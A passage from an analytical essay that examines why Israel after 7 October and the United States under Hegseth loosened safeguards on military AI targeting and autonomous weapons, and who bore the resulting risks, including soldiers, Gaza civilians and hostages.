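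The tools predate the attack of 7 October. Israel had used the Gospel, a program that proposes buildings to bomb, in its 2021 war with Hamas. The former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that it had produced 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 per year. After the attack, the army relied on methods it already had, as the theory of threat rigidity predicts. But it also gave lower-ranking officers the authority to approve strikes, while the theory predicts that commanders will keep decisions for themselves.

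### Fear without defeat

These cases may show that rivalry or shock can make forces accept more risk from military AI, as defeat was expected to do. They may instead show that leaders who are not losing can still believe they are in grave danger. A senior Israeli officer told the New York Times that the army had loosened its rules because it thought the country's existence was at stake. That belief was not absurd on the first day, when gunmen were still inside Israel and nobody knew whether Hezbollah, a much stronger force, would invade from Lebanon.

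Prospect theory also fits Israel better than any theory that depends on losing a war. Israelis had suffered a terrible loss compared with the day before, although their army was in no danger of defeat. Gambling for resurrection is a poor explanation for the first order. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had good reason to fear for his career, but the military changed its rules within hours, before anyone could have been thinking much about the next election.

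If fear was the main cause, the rules should have tightened as the danger passed, and to some extent they did. The New York Times reported that in November 2023 the army halved the number of civilians it would endanger to strike junior militants who posed no immediate threat. That limit was still looser than before the war, even though Israel had long since regained control of its territory. Reduced fear may explain the tightening, but foreign criticism and a need to save ammunition may explain it equally well. Anger may explain why the rules did not return to their prewar level.

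Fear of defeat can explain much less in the American case. Hegseth cut the testing office in peacetime, and in his January memo he claimed a lead over every adversary. But American officials do fear losing that lead. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that American policy had to account for what adversaries were about to bring to battle. In his June memorandum, Trump accused competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight. The United States looks more like the leader in the models of technology races, who cuts safety to stay ahead of a close rival, than like a losing army.

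If any fear of a rival counts as danger, however, the second reading can never be wrong, because every large military power fears somebody. It is more useful to ask what a frightened country still has time to do. Bondar and Mande want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, in training and exercises where it controls the conditions. A country that can follow this advice does not have to learn from accidents in combat. The Pentagon has largely set its own deadlines. Vincent reports that the team building the new drone command aims to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and that its leaders plan to use the defense secretary's existing powers if Congress does not pass a law in time. Kuo's argument implies that a country with too many commitments also has its own reasons to hurry.

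The two countries also exposed different people to the risk. American troops will be the first to suffer if a weapon has a fault that the shrunken testing office missed. In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American servicemembers. He warned that an enemy might trick "hastily fielded systems" into causing an incident, which could lead an ally to close its bases to American forces. The Pentagon is unlikely to have decided to care less about its own soldiers, so it has probably underestimated this risk or persuaded itself that delay would kill more of them.

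Foreigners also face these risks. Early in the war with Iran, the United States bombed a girls' school that it had labelled as a military site, reportedly because its data were out of date. AI may not have been at fault, but a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day has little time to check whether each one is still a military site.

In Gaza the danger fell almost entirely on Palestinians, who had no influence over the army's rules, but it also fell on the hostages. The army said it avoided bombing places where it had signs that hostages were being held, so it could still be careful when it thought Israelis might die. In September 2024 it concluded that a strike on a Hamas commander in November 2023 had probably killed three hostages it had not known were there.
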